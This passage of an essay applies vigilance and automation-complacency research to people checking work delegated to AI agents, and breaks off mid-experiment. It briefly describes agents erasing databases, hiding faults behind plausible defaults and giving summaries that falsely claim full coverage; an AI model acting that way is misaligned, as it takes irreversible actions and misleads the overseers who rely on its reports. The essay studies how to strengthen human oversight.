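# Driver vigilance research applied to checking work delegated to AI agents

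## How supervising a car differs from checking delegated work

Vigilance research studies how well people keep watch for rare events. Its experiments date back to 1948, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth published results from observers who had to spot occasional signals during long watches. Researchers have since studied people who monitor automation in aircraft and cars. A driver who uses an assistance system keeps this kind of watch, looking at the road and staying ready to step in while the software steers and brakes.

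People now also supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on files, software or services. For example, a programmer may ask an agent to add a feature to a web shop, and the agent reads the existing code, writes new code and runs the tests. Often nobody watches while it works. In asynchronous delegation, a person hands over a task, does something else and checks the result later. Much of the vigilance research that could guide this checking comes from people who faced a danger while it unfolded, whereas someone who returns to an agent's work after an hour is checking what has already happened.

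### Two timelines

Suppose a car is going through a gentle motorway curve, with a radius of one kilometre, at 100 km/h. The lane-keeping system stops steering without warning and the car carries straight on. If its wheels are 80 centimetres from the lane marking, they reach it after about 1.4 seconds, and after 3 seconds the car has moved a full lane's width sideways. The driver sees the marking getting closer, turns the wheel, and knows a moment later whether that was enough.

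The time budget is the time between a warning or visible hazard and the moment when it is too late to respond. In the curve it is a second or two. More highly automated cars let the driver look away, and they signal the driver to take over before the car reaches its limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports 7 seconds as a common budget in experiments with distracted drivers. Reaction time is a natural measure in both cases because the driver has to respond within the budget.

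Suppose a developer asks an agent at 10:00 to add refunds to a shop's billing code, then goes to a meeting. At 10:12 the agent writes a rule that refunds the list price, even to customers who paid less because they used a discount code. The test suite contains no discounted orders, so every test passes. The developer returns at 11:00, reads the agent's summary, sees that the tests passed and deploys the code. Three weeks later, a bookkeeper notices that some refunds exceed the original payments.

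Both cases are invented, but *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study of something close to the second. Thirty-six people used a coding agent on short Python tasks, one of which involved approved, refunded and cancelled charges. In some tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the checks that participants had to clear before handing it on. In others, the code was wrong and a failed check, with a comment, exposed the error. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

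The refund rule is a latent error, which is an error already in the work that produces no visible sign until someone inspects it or it causes a failure.

- The discovery delay is the time from the making of an error to its discovery, here three weeks. A later section derives a formula for it.
- The recovery window, W, is the time after the error during which someone can still undo its effects at acceptable cost. At eleven o'clock the repair takes one line of code. Once the refunds have gone out, the shop has to ask customers for money back.
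- The review interval, T, is the time between one check of the delegated work and the next.
- The detection probability, p, is the chance that one check finds an error that is present.
- Prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain an error.

A team can't measure p, the share of errors that reviewers find, from ordinary work because the errors they miss go unrecorded. It can estimate p by planting errors on purpose, known as seeded faults, and measuring the share that reviewers find.

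### Vigilance decrement, complacency and automation bias

People who write about inattentive supervisors often run three terms together. The causes differ, and so do the measurements.

The vigilance decrement is a decline in the detection of rare signals, or a slowing of responses to them, caused by time on task. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that Mackworth found the decline robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging the observer to be especially attentive had no effect. Researchers measure the decrement by comparing early and late stretches of the same watch, mostly using the share of signals detected and reaction times. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* criticises this over-reliance on simple measures. A developer who reads forty changed files in one sitting,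 and reads the last ten badly, would be showing something similar to the decrement.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually after it has worked well. After thirty delegated jobs in a row come back clean, a developer may read only the summary of the thirty-first, even if he isn't tired. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes pilots' failure to sustain attention over hours from their overtrust in systems that almost never fail. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, finds that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

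Measuring complacency properly requires a standard for how much checking would have been enough. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for people's susceptibility to complacency, includes such a standard in its definition: the operator monitors less often than a norm requires, and performance fails as a result. The paper notes that experimenters have often just counted the errors that people missed or caught too slowly. Those counts don't distinguish people who looked too seldom from people who looked and failed to see the error.

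Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The developer reads in the agent's summary that the code handles all refund cases, so never opens the shop's refund policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting contradictory information, and cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Experimenters can measure it by giving people an imperfect aid and counting errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on the aid's wrong advice. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

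They also argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. One careless review can easily involve both. The distinction still matters when designing a remedy, because a break may restore a tired reader but gives a rested one no reason to open a file he has decided to trust.

### Signal detection

Every check ends in a judgement that the work is good or bad, and that judgement is right or wrong. Signal detection theory is the standard way to distinguish the four possible outcomes. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes an observer who places the evidence for a signal on a single scale and answers "present" whenever it exceeds a threshold. When the signal is an error in delegated work, flagging bad work is a hit, passing bad work is a miss, and flagging sound work is a false alarm. Passing sound work is called a correct rejection,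 because the reviewer has rightly rejected the idea that the work contains an error.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell good from bad: the distance between the average evidence from bad work and the average evidence from good work, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold, and so reflects the reviewer's readiness to say "bad"; a higher c means less readiness. If both kinds of evidence follow normal distributions of equal spread, then

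d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. The table uses invented counts for a reviewer who checks 200 pieces of work, 20 of them with an error, which makes the prevalence 10 per cent.

| | Usual performance | Less ready to say "bad" | Less able to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
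| Hits | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Misses | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 18 | 6 | 40 |
| Correct rejections | 162 | 174 | 140 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.81 | 1.83 | 0.76 |
| Criterion c | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.38 |

In the first column the hit rate is 14/20, or 0.70, and the false-alarm rate is 18/180, or 0.10. Their z values are 0.524 and −1.282, which gives a d′ of 1.81. In the other two columns the reviewer finds only half of the errors, so the hit rate alone can't distinguish them. The false-alarm rate can, because it falls when the reviewer has become reluctant to object and rises when the reviewer has become less able to tell good work from bad. Making it easier to raise a doubt might help the reluctant reviewer, but it would do little for one who can no longer see the difference.

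Detection probability p is the hit rate, so it doesn't account for false alarms. A reviewer who sends everything back has a p of 1, even though they haven't distinguished good work from bad.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement reflects a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe how Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion that year, while J. Mackworth and Taylor, using a different task, found a loss of sensitivity. The dispute is hard to settle partly because many vigilance tasks produce hardly any false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that when the false alarm rate starts near zero, it has no room to fall, so researchers cannot distinguish a stricter criterion from lower sensitivity.

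Klein and Feltmate also discuss an explanation Jerison and Pickett raised in 1963, that the observer may have stopped attending to the display altogether. Someone looking away produces neither hits nor false alarms, which in the totals is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with weaker sensitivity. For delegated work, this may well be the explanation to try first. Unlike counts of hits and false alarms, a log of opened files would show that a developer never opened the file with the refund rule, and so did not misjudge it.

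### Which premises of the driving model fail

The picture of a driver supervising automation contains five premises, and asynchronous delegation disturbs all of them to some degree.

| Premise | Driver with assistance | Person returning to an agent's work | Still true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards come in a continuous stream | The road changes every second | The work arrives in one batch, errors included | No |
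| Hazards become visible unaided | Drift shows through the windscreen | A latent error shows only to someone who looks or tests for it | Only if something visibly fails |
| Seconds matter | A late response means a crash | Hours or weeks may remain | Rarely |
| One person watches one system | One driver, one car | The person has other work and may run several agents | Often not |
| The outcome gives immediate feedback | The car returns to its lane or leaves it | An accepted error looks like accepted good work | No |

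The loss of visibility is probably the most harmful difference. A driver who has looked away can look back and see the car drifting, but a developer has to think of discounted orders before they can spot the fault in the refund code. Dissanayake and colleagues set up two kinds of faulty task that differ in this way. The code is wrong in both, but only one kind shows an outward sign of the fault.

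A reviewer can spend an afternoon on a check that a driver must complete at once, but may still start too late. A driver's time budget begins with a warning or a visible hazard, so the driver has at least a chance of using all of it. The recovery window for delegated work begins when the agent makes the error, whether or not anyone knows, and most of it may have passed before the first check. Some errors have almost no recovery window, and even a perfect review afterwards does not prevent them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives file deletions and a coding agent's erasure of databases as examples of irreversible errors.

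Driving only partly satisfies the feedback premise. A driver who glances at a phone for five seconds on an empty straight road learns that nothing happened, which is the kind of lesson that breeds complacency. But the driver does find out promptly about an actual failure. A developer who misses an error sees no sign of it, sometimes for weeks, just as if the work were sound, and so goes without the feedback that helped Mackworth's observers.

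Supervising a car involves one person watching one system, whereas people delegate work largely so they can do something else. This brings delegation closer to the complacency research, because Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency where several tasks compete for attention.

### Live watching, permission requests and later review

A user can watch an agent's actions as they happen and interrupt it, or review the work when it is done. Some agents also stop before certain actions to ask for permission. A single job can involve all three kinds of supervision, which differ in how closely they resemble driving.

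Watching an agent work live is the closest match to supervising a car. The stream is continuous, there is one system to watch, and a quick interruption can prevent harm. But errors don't stand out, since a wrong refund rule looks like any other code as it scrolls by. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched this way. When they did, they skimmed or relied on indirect cues such as an unusually long run. One also found that an agent that had gone off course did not recover when given better instructions, so the practical remedy was to stop it and start again, which is much clumsier than turning a steering wheel.

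Like a car's takeover request, a permission request calls for the person's attention. But the agent waits for the answer, so there is no time budget, and any hurry comes from the user's wish to see the job finished. Each request is also a small signal detection task, in which approving a harmful command is a miss and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. In preliminary interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants mentioned approving commands without examining them as a sign of their own reduced oversight. Even a careful answer covers only the action on the screen. At 10.12, the user would have been right to permit the edit to the billing file, but the refund rule would still have been added.

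The developers in Dhanorkar's study talked most about later review. They had a habit of taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which is how the refund rule gets through. They mostly delegated small tasks, which the researchers suspect is why skipping the live view seemed acceptable, since the agent finished quickly and left little to read. When developers skip the live view on an hour-long job, they have more finished work to inspect at once, and the earliest errors are already an hour old.

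## What theories of monitoring predict when errors stay hidden

Psychologists disagree about why people detect fewer signals late in a watch. Some proposed causes apply only when events keep arriving at a pace the observer doesn't control, but others would also affect a developer reading finished code at their own pace.

### Depleted attention

The most popular explanation is that keeping watch uses up attention. In a typical experiment, observers see a steady series of events, such as pairs of lines on a screen, and decide whether each one is a signal. Grier et al. (2003) put the usual share of signals in laboratory tasks at 2 to 5 per cent, so an observer makes 20 to 50 decisions for every signal. The theory holds that each decision draws on a limited supply of processing capacity. As Fraulini et al. (2017) summarise it, observers use up this capacity faster than they can replenish it,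 so less is left for each new event and sensitivity falls. Grier et al. contrast this account with an older view that vigilance tasks are tedious but undemanding.

In 1979 Raja Parasuraman linked the loss of sensitivity to the combination of a high event rate and a load on memory. The event rate is how often the observer has to judge something, whether or not it is a signal. A task loads memory when the observer has to compare each event with a standard that is no longer visible, such as the brightness of earlier flashes. Judging which of two lines on the screen is longer puts little load on memory, because both lines are in view.

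Depletion needs a continuous stream, since a pause would let the supply recover. A developer reviewing the refund code can pause whenever he likes, and he can put the refund policy next to the code, which removes most of the memory load. Some of that load returns if he has to remember a price definition from a file he closed twenty minutes ago.

Resource theory is hard to test because its supporters have left the term "resources" vague. Helton and Russell (2015) suggest that much of the criticism arises because resource theorists have not specified which resources a watch uses, or have not tested the theory strictly enough.

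### Underload and mind-wandering

A rival account holds that observers get bored because little happens during a watch, so their thoughts turn to something else. In Thomson, Besner and Smilek's 2015 resource-control theory, the observer's capacity stays constant but control over it weakens. *Does Depleting Self-Control Result in Poorer Vigilance Performance?* describes the theory as assuming an inherent bias towards mind-wandering, which draws attention away from the task. Another version attributes the drift to opportunity cost, because attention given to a dull display is unavailable for anything more rewarding.

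Neither version needs events to come quickly. In both, a continuous stream matters mainly because a signal that lasts a second or two can be gone before the observer's attention returns. A refund rule stays in the file, so a developer whose mind wandered for ten lines can read them again, provided he notices that it wandered. The opportunity cost may even be higher for him than for a laboratory observer, because he delegated the job in order to do other work, which he could be doing instead of checking.

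### A shifting criterion, lapses and guesses

Observers may also adopt a stricter criterion as they learn during the watch that signals are rare. This can be quite rational. The criterion that minimises the expected cost of mistakes is

c = ln[(1 − prevalence)/prevalence × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)] / d′

If an observer with a d′ of 2 regards misses and false alarms as equally bad, the best criterion lets them detect 84 per cent of signals when half of all items are signals, 62 per cent when a fifth are, and only 17 per cent when one in fifty is. If a miss is instead 49 times as bad as a false alarm, an observer using the best criterion again detects 84 per cent at one in fifty. A person needs experience of many items to adjust in this way, but the items can arrive at any pace and with any gaps between them.

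Hit and false-alarm rates alone cannot separate a stricter criterion or lower sensitivity from lapses of attention. Researchers can separate them by varying signal strength and plotting how often people respond at each level. The curve's steepness reflects sensitivity, its position reflects the criterion, and its upper and lower ends reflect lapses and guesses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* applied this method to 356 people who judged the distance between two small marks 40 times a minute. The experimenters chose conditions that should encourage a loss of sensitivity, but they found decisive evidence against one. Instead, people's criteria became stricter and their attention lapsed more often.

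McCarley and Yamani, in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, also found some loss of sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, which reanalyses results from 553 people on another task, found none and suggests that the earlier loss came from having to keep the standard in memory. That explanation fits Parasuraman's account of memory load. The reanalysis is also an independent check, since McCarley and Yamani took part in much of the other work on lapses.

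McCarley's *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticises resource depletion theory as at best a qualitative and vague model. A computational model has to put numbers on each proposed cause. The one in Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, comes closer to reviewing work than most, because the signals differ in meaning rather than in appearance. The researchers asked people to imagine monitoring a computer network for malicious activity. Four three-digit numbers appeared every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, and one display in five was malicious. The model gives the chance that a person reports malicious activity as

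P(report) = (1 − φ) × Φ((R − κ)/τ) + φ × π

R is the average of the four numbers, κ is the person's cutoff, and τ is the typical size of the random error in estimating the average. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. The lapse rate, φ, is the share of displays on which the person isn't attending and guesses, and π is the chance that such a guess is "malicious".

Among the 180 people in the analysis, the lapse rate rose from about 5 to 7 per cent between the first and last four minutes, and the share of guesses during lapses that were positive fell from 70 to 56 per cent. Their estimates of the average became slightly more accurate, contrary to what depletion theory predicts. These changes largely cancelled out, so the hit rate barely changed. The cutoff didn't change much either, possibly because the instructions had given people the number 500 as a reference.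 Gyles and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 experiment by Claypoole and colleagues, which also used digits and in which hit rates fell by about 35 percentage points. Signals made up at most 2 per cent of events in that experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

In this experiment, as in mind-wandering accounts, lapses hurt performance because the pace is forced. In delegated work, an unread file is usually approved with the rest, so π is close to zero. Suppose a reviewer would catch 80 per cent of the errors in the files he reads, but skips 40 per cent of the files. If errors are spread evenly across files, his detection probability p is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, even if he never tires.

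### Complacency as a matter of attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to how people divide attention between tasks. When an automated task has worked well, people shift attention from it to tasks they still do manually. If nothing visibly goes wrong, this seems justified, and they give the automation even less attention next time. A failure with noticeable consequences makes them attend to it more again. Automation bias arises from the same inattention, when people neglect evidence that could contradict the system's advice. They may even look at that evidence without taking it in, so a log of opened files can overstate how much a reviewer has checked.

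An agent's report can mislead by including something false or by leaving something out. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associate wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. For example, an agent might wrongly report that its code handles every refund, or it might not mention discounts, leaving the reviewer to think of them.

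This account requires a history of success and other tasks that compete for attention, but it does not require a continuous stream to monitor. Asynchronous delegation meets both requirements. It also weakens the corrective part of the process, because the consequences of a hidden error appear late.

### Bainbridge and the loss of practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of chemical plants and similar processes automate what they can and leave operators to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But operators who no longer control the plant lose the skills they need to take over. People develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it worked, and they retrieve it less efficiently if they rarely use it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former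 manual operators, which later generations would lack. The most successful automated systems, which seldom need intervention, might therefore require the greatest investment in training.

She also thought that monitoring itself was close to impossible. Citing Mackworth, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also have to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though the computer is used because it makes better decisions than they do. If it decides faster and takes more into account, they cannot check in real time that it is following its rules.

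The half-hour limit and the impossibility of real-time checking both concern people who watch a running process. A reviewer of finished code can take breaks and run it on new cases. Bainbridge noted that operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A developer returning from a meeting can also take that time to catch up.

A developer who delegates all billing work for a year gets little practice at thinking of cases such as discounted orders, even if there is no stream of output to monitor. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure. A controller that compensates for a fault keeps the readings normal until it can no longer do so, which is why she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An agent can similarly hide a fault by working around a missing data source with a plausible default.

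### The argument applied to agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who approve an agent's work for long periods lose the skills and critical judgement that approval requires. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, people learn to approve repeated permission requests without looking, and delegation removes the practice that builds expertise.

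Mitchell and colleagues propose, but do not demonstrate, a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants lacked. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, and developers treat those approvals as success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would weaken the next review further.

Some of their remedies apply to watching and others to later review. Breaks and rotation address fatigue within a session, while regular work without AI addresses the loss of skill over months, which is the greater concern for someone who reviews at his own pace. They also recommend batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work before presenting all the changes together, and seeded faults, which are errors planted deliberately. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising the computer's failure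 rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it, but this objection is weaker if the reviewer learns afterwards which errors were planted.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs misses too many errors, so people must assess an agent's actions while it runs. This is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's view that people cannot sustain this kind of watching. The case for real-time assessment is strongest for irreversible actions.

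This is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Its evidence for lasting harm includes developers' accounts of their own disengagement and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures how many agent errors an overseer finds. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results, and replies that a search engine returns material to evaluate while an agent takes actions. Hidden errors also weaken the objection, because people need feedback to adapt, and that feedback may come late or never.

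### How much checking is enough

Checking less need not be a fault, although all of this assumes that it is. In research that began in the 1950s, the engineer and psychologist John Senders used the sampling theorem from communications engineering to work out how often an observer should look at an instrument. If the fastest fluctuation in a reading has a frequency of B cycles per second, an observer must sample the reading at least 2B times per second to reconstruct it. A pointer whose fastest back-and-forth swing takes ten seconds therefore needs a look every five seconds, and a slower pointer needs fewer looks. Real observers vary the interval, looking sooner when a pointer is moving quickly or nearing its limit.

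Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, applied this reasoning to complacency in 2000. Someone with several instruments to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even an observer who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate of checking and find that people check less often than that.

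Complacency researchers can reply by accepting the standard, as in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, whose definition requires monitoring below a norm. They can also compare groups that do the same tasks and differ only in how consistently the automation has worked, as in the 1993 complacency experiment described in the next section. If the optimal monitoring rate is the same for both groups and one monitors worse, that group has fallen short, even if nobody knows the exact optimum.

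*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* gives some support to each side. In its model of a flight simulation with one automated task among several, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently by this measure, as the complacency side would expect. But they became more efficient over time, which is inconsistent with complacency, according to the paper. If growing trust had caused the inefficiency, their monitoring should have become worse.

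Moray and Inagaki's objection applies to delegated work, but Senders' way of finding the optimum does not. It bases the checking rate on how fast an instrument's pointer moves, and finished code doesn't change. The review rate has to depend instead on how common errors are and how much damage they do. Suppose one job in fifty contains an error that would cost £3,000, and a review catches 70 per cent of such errors in time to prevent the loss. Ignoring false alarms, each review saves £42 on average, so a review that costs £25 is worth doing. If only one job in two hundred contains such an error, the saving falls to £10.50, and skipping the review is sensible rather than complacent. How long to leave between reviews is a separate calculation, covered in the section on measures that can replace reaction time.

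### Four predictions for delegated work

The following predictions are inferences from these theories, not findings about people who use agents.

Reviewers' ability to detect errors should decline less within a session when they set their own pace and the evidence stays in view, because these conditions remove the event rate and memory load that Parasuraman identified. Some decline may remain, since people can still become bored or want to get on with other work. This prediction would be less credible if reviewers found far fewer errors in the last files than in the first, even when they could take breaks freely and had every relevant document open.

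People who delegate work to AI agents will probably still check less after repeated success, because this effect depends on a good record and competing tasks, and both are present when they delegate. Whether they are complacent depends on the actual error rate and the stakes, so shorter review times alone are not enough to show complacency.

Reviewers should still miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, because the shift in criterion comes from what people have learned to expect, and a slower pace does not change that. The cutoff stayed stable in the experiment by Gyles and colleagues, so a definite written standard might limit the shift. But a standard such as "refund no more than the customer paid" is much easier to write than one for errors that nobody has thought of.

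Late feedback should leave reviewers' confidence badly calibrated, so how sure they feel will not match how often they are right. Suppose one job in ten contains an error and a developer reviews thirty jobs. If he catches every error, the chance that all thirty look clean to him is about 4 per cent. It rises to 21 per cent if he catches half of the errors, and 55 per cent if he catches a fifth. The more errors he misses, the more reliable the agent looks to him, and by the time one surfaces three weeks later, he has already trusted the jobs he reviewed in between.

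## Laboratory experiments on watching and taking over

A person supervising a machine can fail to notice a problem, notice it late, or notice it in time and do nothing. Experimenters have often lumped these outcomes together when judging how well people monitor. Many experimenters rely on reaction time, which can be measured only when a person notices something and responds to it.

A developer who spots the wrong refund rule at eleven o'clock has hours to fix it, so a few seconds' delay doesn't matter. He does more harm if he reads past the rule, or if he finds it odd but assumes the agent had a reason for it.

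### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth began his experiments at the request of Britain's Royal Air Force, where people already suspected that attention faded during long watches. His observers watched a simplified stand-in for a radar screen, a blank dial with a pointer that moved one small step every second. Twelve times each half hour, or about once in 150 movements, the pointer moved a double step, which the observer had to report.

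Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half hour and then declined more gradually for the rest of the two-hour watch. An observer who watched for only one hour would therefore not have avoided the steepest loss.

Mackworth's results mostly concern failures to notice. A double step is over in a moment, so an observer who misses it has little chance of noticing it late. An observer with a strict criterion may have half-noticed a double step and didn't report it, but a count of misses doesn't show how often that happened. The task involved no automation or competing work, so it is evidence about how people keep watch over time, not about misplaced trust in a machine.

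### Automation that fails at a steady rate

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides evidence about trust from a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people flew the simulation for four 30-minute sessions, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while software monitored for system faults. The software missed some faults, which the participants had to catch themselves.

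*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up used with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. The software caught 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability, leaving the rest to the participant. In one group, reliability stayed high for half the participants and low for the others. In the other group, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. When the software missed a fault, a gauge's pointer moved off centre but a green "OK" light stayed on. If the participant didn't press the right key within ten seconds, the computer corrected the fault.

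The groups differed significantly in all twelve blocks except the first. After the fourth block, people with variable automation were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults the automation missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but never reached the variable group's detection rate.

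Reaction times did not differ between the groups, so an experimenter who had measured only speed would have found no complacency at all.

Surprisingly, it made no difference whether the constant software was good or poor. Participants whose software missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose software missed two, even though they had more than three times as many chances to learn that it was fallible. The researchers had predicted that people using an unchanging system would decide early how well it worked. An agent that makes mistakes at a steady, familiar rate might have the same effect, but a study of 24 people watching gauges can't establish that.

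The experiment also partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Both groups were told to concentrate on tracking and fuel, so some neglect of the gauges was reasonable. But the variable group caught more faults without performing significantly worse on the other two tasks. The constant group could apparently have checked the gauges better without doing much worse on those tasks, though the experiment may have missed a small decline.

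The 1993 paper reports that when monitoring was the only task, people detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, and the difficulty came from having other work to do. A developer who glances at an agent's changes between meetings is in a similar position to the people with three tasks. If he sets aside half an hour for the review, he is closer to those with one task, although a pointer that has moved off centre is much easier to recognise than a refund rule that ignores discounts.

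### Watching the road from an automated car

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton tested drivers for Mackworth's decrement. Participants watched the road for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, which fits the depletion account of vigilance better than the idea that watching is merely dull.

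Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018) reports that drivers detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. This is a relative fall, so the number of extra misses depends on how many hazards drivers detected at first. For every 100 hazards, a fall from 90 detected to 63 would mean 27 more misses, while a fall from 50 to 35 would mean 15 more.

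A follow-up from the same research group examined how the demands of the task affect detection. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports that drivers' ability to react to hazards fell by as much as 21 per cent after 40 minutes, though that figure is the largest fall. In Rice University's *Warning* (2019), Greenlee concludes that drivers must stay ready to take over until automation is completely reliable, and that they are not doing so. The follow-up makes the earlier experiment's result more credible, but both experiments used a simulated drive and share researchers.

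These drivers got worse even though they had only the road to watch, while the people who had only gauges to watch did very well. This may be because hazards were less clear on the road, where many things might be dangerous, than on a gauge, which is either centred or not. The gauge watchers also had immediate feedback, because the pointer jumped back to the centre whenever they caught a fault. Mackworth had already found that feedback could reduce the decrement. People checking an agent's work have neither advantage, because errors are hard to tell from sound work and they may not find out quickly that a correct objection was right.

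The drivers who reacted more slowly may have seen the hazards later, or seen them on time but taken longer to act. A simulator study that records eye movements can show which happened. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compares ordinary driving with Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise. In all three events where a hazard developed, drivers began to respond significantly later under automation and came closer to a collision.

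The evidence that drivers looked later under automation was much weaker. The researchers found a difference in when drivers first looked at a pedestrian, but they describe it as an isolated result, in a version of the event where no hazard developed, and suspect it arose by chance. Most people responded to hazards proactively when driving manually. The extra delay under automation seems to have come mainly between looking and acting.

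### Takeover time

*Highly automated driving* describes an experiment with a simulated car that lets the driver look away. People could read a text on a side screen until the car showed an alert and sounded a prompt. They then had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the steering wheel or push a button on the wheel.

Liang and colleagues, whose review covers 100 articles, define takeover time as the interval between the request to take over and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count that input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. Some instead measure the time until the driver's hands return to the wheel, but this hardly varies between situations. The movement may be largely a reflex, and drivers can make it before they know what is wrong.

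The review summarises a 2019 meta-analysis in which Zhang and colleagues collected 520 takeover cases from the literature. The mean takeover time across studies was 2.72 seconds, with individual study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Also in 2019, Favarò and colleagues analysed 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, whose means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds for these takeovers. They take the difference between the two collections as a warning that times from driving simulators may not hold in real cars.

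Response times also vary with conditions within a single experiment. In one by Körber and colleagues, young drivers who were not on the phone took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Averages also hide the slowest people. Most responses are quick, but a minority take much longer, so a car designed around the average driver would leave that minority too little time.

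Drivers also generally take longer to take over when they have more time to do so. Wu and colleagues gave people time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and measured average takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found the same general pattern across studies. Because takeover time depends partly on the time available, it is a poor guide to how well someone supervises when they have hours to respond. For example, a developer may take 40 minutes to answer an agent's question because they were at lunch.

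Even in cars, the first response takes up only a small part of the time a driver needs. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the time budgets that various experimenters had recommended, mostly between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, the first response took 2.65 seconds, leaving a buffer of 6 seconds in which the driver can finish the manoeuvre and the system can allow for error in predicting the response. They propose that outcomes improve as the buffer grows, then decline when it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. The proposal is qualitative, and they call for experiments to quantify it.

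A takeover request largely removes the risk that the driver won't notice a problem, because the car signals that something is wrong. These experiments can therefore measure how quickly people respond to an alert, but not how many problems they would have found by themselves. An AI agent that writes a wrong refund rule without detecting the error won't alert the person checking its work.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

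In experiments published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues tested people in a real car without the warning. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video from two of these experiments to determine when each of 76 drivers reacted, touched the wheel and steered. The drivers had spent 30 minutes on a Swedish test track in a Volvo that appeared to drive itself. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation.

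The researchers had told all the drivers to supervise the car continuously and step in when needed, and had warned that they might need to do so for objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away got reminders to look ahead. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. As it came over a crest, an obstacle, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, appeared about 11 seconds ahead. The vehicle in front soon hid the obstacle again, then swerved out of the lane and exposed it about 3 seconds before impact. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning.

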